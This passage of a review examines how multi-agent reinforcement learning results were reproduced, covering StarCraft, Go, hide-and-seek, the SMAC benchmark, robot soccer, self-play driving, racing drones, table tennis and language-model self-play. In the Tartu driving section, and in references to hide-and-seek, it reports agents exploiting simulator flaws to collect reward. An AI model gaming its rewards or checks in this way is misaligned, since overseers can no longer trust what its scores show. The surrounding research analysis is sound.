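DeepMind described AlphaStar's training in detail and supplied pseudocode, but not at first the working code. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) notes that the implementation was not public and that the computation would be too expensive for most amateurs and small laboratories. (DeepMind has since put an AlphaStar package on GitHub.)

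*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates what a repeat would cost. AlphaStar's league had 12 agents, and each used 32 of Google's machine-learning processors, called TPUs, for 44 days. At $8 per hour for each processor, that comes to

$$12 \times 32 \times (44 \times 24) \times \$8 \approx \$3.2 \text{ million}.$$

The estimate excludes tuning and evaluation. It also has no term for the 50,400 ordinary processor cores that AlphaStar's training used.

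A team at the Chinese company Tencent tried to get by with less. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, compare the two systems:

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Races | All three | Zerg only |
| Maps | Four | One |
| Human games to imitate | 971,000 | 309,571 |
| Network parameters | 139 million | 20 million |
| Machine-learning hardware | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 graphics processors |
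| Ordinary processor cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Games played at once | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| Training time | 44 days | 57 days |

The hardware is hard to compare directly, but Han and colleagues also report that their system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate.

Han and colleagues at Tencent began by copying AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, with one main agent and four exploiters. The agents improved, but in several runs the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. AlphaStar regularly resets its exploiters to the network that imitates human players, and they become strong enough to threaten the main agent again within one training period. On Tencent's hardware, a period of the original length would have taken more than ten days, and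 shorter periods produced exploiters that could hardly catch up with the main agent. Tencent's imitation network was also weaker, struggling against players in the Platinum league, one below the Diamond league that DeepMind's network had reached.

Han and colleagues then changed the method in four ways:

1. They trained several copies of the imitation network further on human games with particular units or strategies, so that some exploiters started out as specialists.
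2. They let some exploiters continue from an earlier version that was slightly weaker than the main agent, instead of always starting over.
3. They wrote rules for a few situations, such as which building to put up after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained the main agent to follow them.
4. For the last 15 days, they penalised the main agent for moving too far from its own previous saved version in the first four minutes of a game.

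The resulting agents won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked human players. Two of the players, who accounted for 24 of the games, were at Master level and played Zerg although they specialised in other races. The other two were Grandmasters with experience of Zerg, and they lost 11 of their 12 games. If we treat those 12 games as independent, the exact 95% interval for the agents' win rate starts at about 62%. Han and colleagues could not get an official rating to compare with AlphaStar's, because that needed permission from the game's publisher.

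Han and colleagues reproduced expert-level play with one race on one map, using a modified method. In their abstract, they describe the modifications as necessary at this scale. Their evidence is a set of one-week comparisons, because repeating the full 57-day run would have taken too many resources. The failure of their close copy of AlphaStar doesn't count against the original, which had 30 times the throughput and played three races. They think that playing only Zerg against Zerg made it harder to discover new strategies.

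Small details of training also mattered. The imitation agent beat the game's "Elite" built-in opponent 90% of the time when training weighted some human games more heavily than others, and 68% of the time when it weighted them all equally. An outsider who missed this step when rebuilding the system would have started the league with a much weaker agent.

Tencent released its code and trained networks, and others have done the same. By SenseTime's own assessment, the Chinese company's agent DI-star matched top professionals in several games after five weeks of training. SourcePulse's *DI-star by opendilab* says the released agents play only Zerg against Zerg, and lists the best of them at Master or Grandmaster level. A smaller project, *mini AlphaStar*, keeps nearly all of AlphaStar's techniques and provides its final trained model, but its developers warn that even this version can hardly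 be trained on a laptop. These releases are useful to other researchers, but a strong Zerg player is still well short of what DeepMind demonstrated with three races.

### Why Go programs were easier to rebuild

DeepMind did not publish the code for AlphaZero, its program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. The papers describing it gave enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it, although they had to make some assumptions. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists several open versions, including Leela, Facebook's ELF and Tencent's PhoenixGo, as well as a student project, scaled down for small computers, that plays games such as Connect Four.

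*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that efforts to rebuild the earlier AlphaGo mostly made little progress. They advanced quickly after AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by self-play and so required no collection of human games. Facebook's program went on to beat top Go players 20 to 0. Chess rebuilds had a further advantage because anyone could test them against existing strong conventional programs.

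Outsiders have much less help of this kind with StarCraft. AlphaStar depended on nearly a million human games, and Tencent had to recruit people to measure how well its agent played. Closed code is an obstacle, but AlphaZero's history suggests that outsiders can overcome it when the method is simple, the data come from self-play and they can measure the agent's strength for free.

The ring attack on KataGo also worked against the Go rebuilds Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness could not have been just a bug in KataGo's code. Re-running KataGo alone could not have ruled that out.

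### Hide-and-seek, rebuilt and reinvented

The best reproduction of hide-and-seek is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that spreads reinforcement learning over thousands of processors and tests it on OpenAI's game. The test used the same environment settings, network and learning parameters as OpenAI's 2019 experiment. OpenAI's training system was closed, and the open systems that Mei and colleagues tried could not handle the very large batches that the experiment needs.

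Mei and colleagues' agents went through the first four stages: chasing, building shelters, using ramps and locking the ramps away. The researchers measured progress only up to ramp locking, so the result does not extend to box surfing or the defence against it. Yi Wu worked on both this paper and the 2019 one, so this rebuild of the training system is not a fully independent test.

Mei and colleagues report reaching the fourth stage up to five times as fast as OpenAI. OpenAI did not disclose its hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the speedup is due to better software. But the agents also needed fewer games, and that comparison does not depend on hardware. Mei and colleagues think their system is less affected by network delays and outdated data. When they doubled the area of the playground, the agents took almost twice as long to reach the same stage on the same hardware. The largest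 of these runs used more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 high-end graphics processors, so a rebuild of this kind is still beyond most university groups.

Despite its title, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) describes something quite different from the original. Its agents fly, which would make ramps pointless, so the hiders protect themselves by blocking doors and windows. The agents train through four levels of increasing difficulty. When trained without these levels for comparison, the hiders only learned to run away.

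Kamal and colleagues' hiders learned to shut themselves in, but the design also rewards them for closing a door or window. The original game did not reward building itself, and that was central to its result. The new experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to build shelters when a reward encourages it, but does not test whether competition alone is enough.

Kamal and colleagues also get the speed comparison wrong. Their abstract compares their 2.3 million steps with "25 million steps" in the original, but the original figure is 25 million episodes, which at 240 steps each is 6 billion steps. The gap is far larger than they claim, though it means little because the tasks and rewards are so different. *AgentGarten*, with its pretrained agents and written playbooks, is likewise a test in a new setting.

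### One algorithm, many scores

Most research on cooperative agents uses much smaller tasks, which other groups have the resources to run. The most popular task has been the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, released in 2019. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in player, and the usual score is the share of battles won. SMAC has 23 maps with different armies.

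Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative agents published between 2016 and 2022. The algorithm those papers used most was QMIX. It learns a value $Q_i$ for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team,

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0,$$

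where the exact form of $f$ also depends on the state. The condition means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then pick its own best action, and together these picks form the joint action that the network rates highest. An older method, VDN, simply adds the values up.

Many papers tested QMIX on the same maps, but on several maps their scores differed widely. Gorsane and colleagues examined one map, MMM2, and found that the version of the environment and the length of training explained part of the spread. Scores still differed when both of these and every other reported detail matched, so something the papers left out must have caused the remaining difference.

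A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, so readers could not tell whether a gap between two methods was larger than the normal variation between runs. Many did not report how often the agents were evaluated or over how many test episodes. Even in 2021, about 40% had no ablation study, a test in which researchers remove one part of a new method to see whether it matters.

Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of maps can change how algorithms rank. They took the original SMAC data, with five runs of four algorithms on 14 maps, and confirmed the published conclusion that QMIX was the best. Then they kept only six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a typical selection at the time. On those six, QMIX and VDN did not differ in performance, and VDN learned faster. This is one of 3,003 possible selections of six maps, so the result doesn't show how often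 the ranking would change.

They responded by proposing a standard evaluation protocol. An overlapping team then checked 29 more papers, dated April to December 2022, in *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023). QMIX's scores still varied a lot, except on easy maps that are trivial for newer methods. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%, although with so few papers a drop of that size could be chance. Reporting of uncertainty had not meaningfully changed. Most of these papers must have been under way before the protocol appeared, so we can't judge from them whether it worked.

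### When older methods are tuned properly

A new method nearly always looks better than older ones in the paper that introduces it. One possible reason is that the researchers put more effort into tuning it. Several groups have tested this by tuning the older methods with similar effort.

The best-known case is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the general-purpose algorithm behind OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek. It limits how far one update can change the policy. If an action turned out better than expected by an amount $A$, and the new policy chooses it $\rho$ times as often as the old one did, PPO maximises

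$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the policy gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one go.

According to Singh and colleagues, Chao Yu and colleagues found in 2021 that PPO, which was not designed for teams, could match the more complex methods that combine agents' values, both in final performance and in the amount of experience it needed. Other work found that QMIX was competitive with its supposed successors once researchers chose its settings well. Fully independent learners have often performed well too.

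These results suggest that some of the published progress came from better tuning, though they don't prove that the specialised methods are useless. Researchers were slow to react. Only 16% of the newer papers in Singh and colleagues' sample used the team version of PPO, and comparisons with independent learners had become rarer.

Even the rule for choosing between actions with equal values can decide which method wins a comparison. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared independent learners with a central learner that keeps one table of values for the whole team, in a task where two predators hunt two prey on a grid. On the larger grid, the winner depended on this tie-breaking rule. Ties were common there because all values start at zero and many actions had never been tried. The agents reached only about half of the 11.3 million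 possible states, and most of those only once or twice.

All the agents had passed a check that they had learned something, and the study used ten seeds per condition. Running the same code with the same seed gives the same result, so a re-run would have repeated the mistake. A second programmer working from the description might well have handled ties differently and noticed the problem.

### Winning by the clock

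SMAC had a more basic flaw, which Benjamin Ellis and colleagues exposed in 2022 when they introduced its successor, SMACv2. Every battle on a given SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, so a team can learn a fixed sequence of moves without observing the enemy. Ellis and colleagues tested this by training policies that observed little more than the number of steps since the battle began. These policies could still win on some maps.

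(Singh and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that SMAC can be solved purely by memorising time steps. The result holds for some maps, not for all 23.)

Agents trained with QMIX and the other methods could observe the battle, and may well have reacted to it rather than replaying memorised moves. But a high win rate on one of these maps is no longer evidence that they reacted. By 2021 the best reported win rates on most of the popular maps were already close to 100%, so the maps were also of little use for comparing good methods. SMACv2 varies the units and their starting positions, which makes a memorised sequence much less useful.

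### Do the rankings hold on other tasks?

If researchers had tuned their methods to SMAC, the methods should do worse on other tasks. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents, such as foraging, moving shelves in a warehouse and cooking in Overcooked. The table gives average returns over five seeds. MAPPO is the team version of PPO, and MAA2C is an older, related method. MASER extends QMIX, while EMC and CDS extend QPLEX, which is similar to QMIX. All three extensions had done very well on SMAC.

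| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | MASER | QPLEX | EMC | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents, 8 by 8 grid | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30 by 30 grid | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents | 6.9 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 287 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 0 | 187 |
| Cooperative Pong | −0.3 | 13 | 200 | 104 | 198 | 197 | 197 |

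In these five tasks, MASER never beat QMIX and EMC never beat QPLEX, although both extensions are supposed to help agents explore when rewards are rare. But MASER had the best score on another task, in which four agents unlock rooms by standing on pressure plates, and CDS did very well in the warehouse. MAPPO and MAA2C were among the most consistent methods overall, but both did very badly at Cooperative Pong.

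Papadopoulos and colleagues see this as support for the suspicion that the field has overfitted to a few benchmarks. The results fit that view, but unsuitable settings could also explain them. They used default settings or those recommended in the original papers, and did little tuning. A method may have failed because it only ever worked on SMAC, or because its SMAC settings were wrong for the new task. They report that preliminary tests showed no significant differences between settings, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The uncertainty ranges are 75% intervals, narrower than the usual 95%, and SMAC itself was not among the tasks.

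### Cost, closed code and changing games

The amount of computing needed to train the largest systems seems to be the main reason so few people have reproduced them. Tencent understood AlphaStar's method well and had far more hardware than a university, yet its close copy got stuck. Mei and colleagues got through four stages of hide-and-seek once they had a system that could train on the original scale. Training time can be a problem even on small benchmarks. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' warehouse tasks, EMC took an average of 19 days to train, compared with nine hours for MAA2C, and few groups will run a method that slow with 20 seeds.

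Dozens of groups could afford to run QMIX, and did, so cost can't explain the disagreement over it. Each group lacked a full account of what the others had done. Published code would help a great deal here, since it contains the details that papers omit. It would have been less useful to someone trying to rebuild AlphaStar without the necessary computers.

Game updates matter most for comparisons over time. OpenAI switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against OG, and SMAC scores depend partly on which version of the game is used. DI-star's trained agents come with a recommended version of StarCraft II. Updates can eventually make an old agent unusable, and other software also becomes outdated, as DeepNash's did. Researchers can still train new agents after a game update, but it mainly prevents them from testing those agents under the old conditions, against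 the opponents of the time.

All of this makes a failed reproduction hard to interpret. The rebuilders may have had too little computation, missed an unreported detail, used another version or made a mistake. For example, Papadopoulos and colleagues report results for ten of their 11 algorithms in the Overcooked kitchen called Coordination Ring. All ten failed, with average returns of 0.13 or less, and they list the kitchen among the hardest open challenges. Yet in experiments that Gessler and colleagues published the same year, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 214 in a kitchen of that name. The most likely reason is a difference in the training setup, perhaps in how often the agents received a reward while learning.

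## Robots and other physical systems

A policy can perform worse on a robot than in a simulator because the two differ in small details, some of which affect performance. Rebuilt systems miss their published scores for much the same reason. Researchers still do most training in simulation because trial and error takes many attempts and real robots break. They then copy the trained policy onto the robot, often without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

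### The gap between simulation and hardware

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoid robots to play soccer. Their real robots caused problems that an idealised simulator leaves out:

- Delay: the robot was supposed to choose an action every 25 milliseconds, but its computer often took longer.
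- Wear: hip joints worked loose and joint sensors lost their calibration, so the robots needed regular maintenance.
- Sensing errors: the cameras that tracked the ball sometimes lost sight of its reflective markers, especially near the corners of the pitch.
- Contact: the impact of a foot on the ground or the ball could break the gears in the knee.

The simulated motors also delivered exactly the force requested, while the real motors' force depended on the battery. This dependence limited play to five or ten minutes per charge.

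The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator during training. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings, such as friction and delay, training looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big],$$

where $J(\pi, \xi)$ is the expected return under those settings. The policy has to work across the whole range, and the hope is that the real robot falls somewhere inside it.

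In each episode, Haarnoja and colleagues randomized the floor's friction, delayed the observations by 10 to 50 milliseconds, shifted the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees and attached up to half a kilogram to the 3.5 kg robot. They also pushed it every few seconds. Agents trained without any of this fell over every step or two on the real robot and could not score. The researchers varied only a few properties because too much variation can make a policy overly cautious.

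### Robot soccer, from first skills to the real pitch

The robots are 51 cm tall, have 20 motorised joints and play one against one on a pitch of 5 by 4 metres. Unlike the round-bodied players in the simulated soccer described earlier, they have to learn to stay on their feet. Haarnoja and colleagues divided the training into stages:

1. One policy learns to get up from the ground, guided by poses from the robot's ready-made routine. Another learns to score against an untrained opponent, which falls over almost immediately.
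2. A new policy learns the whole game. At first it has to stay close to the get-up skill when it is on the ground and to the scoring skill when it is upright.
3. During this second stage, it plays against earlier copies of itself. These come from the first quarter of its saved versions, so that the opponents improve slowly.
4. The researchers copy the policy onto the real robots without further training.

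In stage 2, the policy maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,Q - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{skill}}),$$

where $Q$ is its estimated return and the KL term measures how far its choices depart from those of the relevant skill. Once the estimated return passes a threshold, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the policy is free to improve on what it was taught. Without the two skills, training got stuck. Agents rewarded only for goals rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg, and agents with additional rewards stood up and stayed where they were.

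Only one agent learned at a time, because its opponents were frozen copies. In a comparison with five seeds per method, self-play did slightly better than training directly against the six opponents used for evaluation.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared the learned movements with the routines available for the robot, after tuning its walking and turning:

| Movement | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
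|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | – | 2.77 m/s | – |

The gains in walking, turning and getting up are large. The abstract also reports a 34% faster kick, but only the learned kick had a run-up. From a standing start, it was slightly slower than the scripted one. The scripted walk was not a strong baseline either. Haarnoja and colleagues cite a study that optimised walking controllers of the type used by top robot soccer teams and reached 0.45 m/s, although only in simulation.

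In a reliability test, the robot had ten seconds to get up and score. It scored in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. The exact 95% interval for the real robot runs from about 43% to 72%, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. In ten further real trials, a motionless opponent stood between the robot and the ball. The robot walked around the opponent every time and scored nine goals. In 14 control trials with a clear path, it went straight to the ball and scored 13 goals.

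A similar test of defending took place in simulation, again with an opponent that did not move. The trials are therefore much better evidence about movement than about competition. The evidence from matches between two moving robots consists of selected extracts. The pitch also had 14 cameras, which supplied the positions of the ball and both players. Work on agents that used only their own camera was still preliminary.

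### Self-play driving

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gigaflow, a traffic simulator in which up to 150 road users share each world. A single network with six million parameters controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, so they all learn at the same time. Each road user has randomly chosen reward weights, which make some drivers cautious and others willing to run a red light. No driver can observe another's weights or destination.

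A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks built by other groups. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on recorded traffic. The policy beat the best earlier system on all three, although those systems were specialized and the policy had not trained on any of the benchmarks' driving data.

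This is good evidence of generality, with two qualifications. First, Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's synthetic maps, so the CARLA result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads than the other two. Second, simple driver programs controlled the other vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax, although the abstract describes driving "amidst human drivers". In Waymax, these vehicles followed paths that people had driven.

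Some of the human-like behaviour was directly rewarded, including keeping to the centre of the lane and stopping at red lights. The agents also learned habits that had no reward term of their own, including taking turns when lanes merged, waiting for a gap before turning across traffic, and making three-point turns when the road was blocked. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After 100 million simulated steps the agents left their lanes and crashed, but after 100 billion they all got through reliably. The policy also scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human driving, better than several methods trained on human data.

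### Why 3 million km between incidents is not a safety record

In a long simulated test, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures are not comparable because every road user in the test ran the same policy, with settings that put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances. The test result is like a self-play score in Hanabi, where agents did very well with copies of themselves and badly with unfamiliar partners.

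The cars also get their information from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensors could supply it in that form.

The record is quite different in other traffic. In Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined them all and considered only five avoidable, blaming the rest mainly on the benchmark's other vehicles and on scenes that began with a collision. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so even five avoidable collisions amount to at least one per 900 km. The difference shows how much the collision rate depends on the other traffic. This rate isn't a road safety figure either, because short benchmark scenes are not a sample of ordinary driving. The researchers say that the work took place entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world have to wait until the policy is transferred to real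 vehicles.

### An attempt to follow Gigaflow in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. Their better driver in most respects was a transformer network:

| Test | Gigaflow | Tartu transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, Leaderboard routes | 93 | 29 |
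| CARLA driving score, LAV routes | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA driving score, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% |

The low scores do not refute the original, because this was a test in a new setting rather than a strict reproduction. The Tartu network was a tenth of the size, had 57 years of driving experience instead of 9,500, and had never trained on CARLA's maps. Different rules also explain part of the gap. About 84% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed occurred because CARLA, unlike their own simulator, penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

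In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The penalty applied only to crossing the line, which covered only the car's own lane. As in hide-and-seek, the agents had exploited a flaw in the simulation.

The most informative tests concern right of way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the agents changed the outcome in only one encounter. The policy had evidently learned a way of deciding who goes first other than the traffic code's rule, which it had not been rewarded for following. Its method works between copies of the same policy but could be dangerous with a person who expects to have priority. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human driving data, the approach taken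 in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

### Racing drones

Drones have produced some of the clearest hardware results for agents trained to compete. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* by Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), two agents learned at the same time, each with its own network. An agent earned 10 points for passing a gate ahead of its rival, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. The agents learned to fly fast and sometimes to block, though nothing directly rewarded speed, overtaking or blocking.

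The real drones weighed 32 grams and flew indoors while 25 cameras tracked them. The average speed of drones trained in competition differed by 0.43 m/s between simulation and reality, compared with 0.76 m/s for a drone trained alone to make progress along the track. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that competition with simple rewards improves transfer. That may be true, but their hardware comparison changed both the reward and the number of agents, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

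Each pair of methods flew only three real races on a given track. The competitive agent had won 66% of its simulated races against one unfamiliar opponent, but it drew all three real ones. The opponent transferred badly from simulation and flew erratically, and the competitive agent crashed twice while clearly in the lead and once at the start. An agent that transfers well by itself may therefore still fail if its opponent transfers badly.

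In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by using more varied opponents. One agent learned at a time. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself in 75% of cases, and otherwise came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, some of which had trained alone and ignored other drones. The simulator also modelled the air that each drone pushes down onto the others. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

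The researchers raced up to four real drones at speeds of up to 22 m/s. Their human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Each race was three laps, and any drone that crashed was out of the race.

| Setting | Real trials | Average share of race completed, AI | Same, Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 13 AI runs, 10 human runs | 100% | 100% |
| One AI drone against Schaepper | 5 races | 100% | 53% |
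| Three AI drones against Schaepper | 4 races | 92% | 58% |
| Four AI drones | 3 races | 91% | – |

The AI drones were faster than Schaepper and beat him in nearly every race, but the evidence that they are safer than human pilots is weaker. Schaepper never crashed when flying alone. When chasing a faster opponent, he flew a quicker first lap than he had alone (6.06 seconds instead of 6.63) and crashed far more often. The nine races show how one pilot reacted to being behind, and other pilots may react differently. A motion-capture system also gave the AI drones the position and speed of every competitor, while Schaepper had the view from his drone's camera.

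The reported halving of collisions relative to drones trained alone comes from simulation. In simulated races, four agents that had learned together almost never collided, because each had settled into its own line around the track. But when Geles and colleagues raced one of these policies against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. The policy trained against varied opponents completed about 90% with four drones, but only 56% with eight.

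### Table tennis

Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, has the strongest record against people of any robot covered here. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, as Walia (2026) reports in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. Between February and April 2026 it beat seven ranked professionals under official rules, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). One of them was Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world. These wins show that Ace can beat top professionals, but a list of wins doesn't give its win rate.

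Ace is also good evidence for transfer. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) reports that policies trained in simulation worked directly in matches against people. But Ace responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. Sony attributes Ace's performance to fast vision, fast control and reinforcement learning, so the matches are weak evidence of what agents gain from learning together.

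A humanoid robot provides a more direct test of self-play. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the robot to hit targets and to choose them in separate stages. It first learned to return balls to a requested spot, partly in simulated rallies against an earlier copy of itself. The researchers then froze these movement skills and used self-play to train a second policy that only chose where to aim. In simulation, this policy won 89% of points against a player that always aimed at the centre, 82% against one that aimed randomly and 73% against one that aimed away from its opponent. Both sides had identical movement skills, so the difference must come from the choice of targets.

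The real robot played complete 11-point games against one recreational player, with external systems tracking the ball and the person. These games show that the whole system works on hardware, but the advantage of the learned strategy was measured in simulation.

Footage of two robots playing each other doesn't necessarily show multi-agent learning. *HITTER* (2025) describes two real humanoids that kept up a table tennis rally after a person started it. Both ran the same policy and had never trained together.

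### Simulation-only work and the missing field comparisons

Some studies with practical aims have been tested only in simulation. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a racing team's decisions about fuel, battery use, tyres and pit stops, using a simulation with two cars and one decision per lap. The agents learned to time their stops in response to the rival, including the "undercut", in which a team changes tyres early to gain time on the car ahead. The agents use only information that a team would have during a race, so a team could in principle use them, but the study does not show that they would improve a real team's results.

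Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also worked only in simulation. They trained the pursuers and the target drone in alternation. The target soon learned to fly along the edge of the arena, because the pursuers tended to avoid the risk of crossing the boundary, so the researchers penalised it for flying there. They left out target detection and acknowledge that this and the empty arena limit the practical relevance of the results.

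No published study compares the robots, drones or driving policies described here with existing systems in everyday use. The warehouse, traffic-light and power-grid tasks in the earlier benchmarks were simulated. Geles and colleagues name warehouse logistics and search and rescue as possible applications, but write that fast coordination among several robots is still largely confined to simulation. In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues consider that their policies collide and leave the road too often for real traffic.

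## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

A language model may bargain or deceive well in its first conversation because it has learned from text in which people do both, whereas a robot's policy usually starts from random weights and has to learn how to deal with a rival during training.

Some researchers train groups of such models by reinforcement learning, which changes the models' weights. Others leave the weights alone and study how agents react to each other's messages and work. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c_t$ for all the text an agent has received by step $t$, the agent draws its action from

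$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c_t).$$

Multi-agent reinforcement learning makes lasting changes to an agent's parameters $\theta$. When an agent adapts only within a conversation, its context $c_t$ grows while $\theta$ stays fixed, so it loses the adaptation when the next conversation starts unless somebody passes on its notes.

### Where a behaviour can come from

When two language-model agents cooperate in a social dilemma, they may be imitating the text they learned from or following a prompt that tells them to be helpful. A person may have stepped in, or each agent may be responding to what the other did. The transcript can look the same in all these cases, so researchers need a separate control for each:

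| Possible source | Control |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Give the same model the task alone, before it has trained with or met other agents |
| Prompt | Change one instruction and keep everything else |
| Human steering | Shut people out, or log everything they send |
| Interaction | Keep the model and prompt, and change only what agents see of each other |

If researchers also change the weights, they need to compare self-play with an equal amount of training without an opponent. Otherwise, they can't tell whether any improvement came from playing against another agent or just from the extra training.

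### Self-play that changes the weights

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple trading game. They wanted to know whether the models would also get better at mathematics and other reasoning. Training works like this:

1. One model plays both sides of a game. The prompt tells it which player it is.
2. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. Only the move affects the game.
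3. At the end, the winner's return is +1 and the loser's is −1. A draw gives 0 to both.
4. For each game $G$ and role $p$, the system keeps a running average of the return, $b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p$, and computes the advantage $A = R_p - b_{G,p}$.
5. If $A$ is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that role more likely. If it is negative, training makes it less likely.

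If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a score of 0.4 and the second −0.4, subtracting each player's average from the 1 point for a win leaves 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. This way, the model doesn't get extra credit just for moving first. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

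The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
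| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Skill carried over, but mostly in the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may largely bring out abilities that ordinary training after pretraining also brings out. The game results are consistent with this. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model won 18.7% of games on average, the self-play model 59.5%, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model 57.6%.

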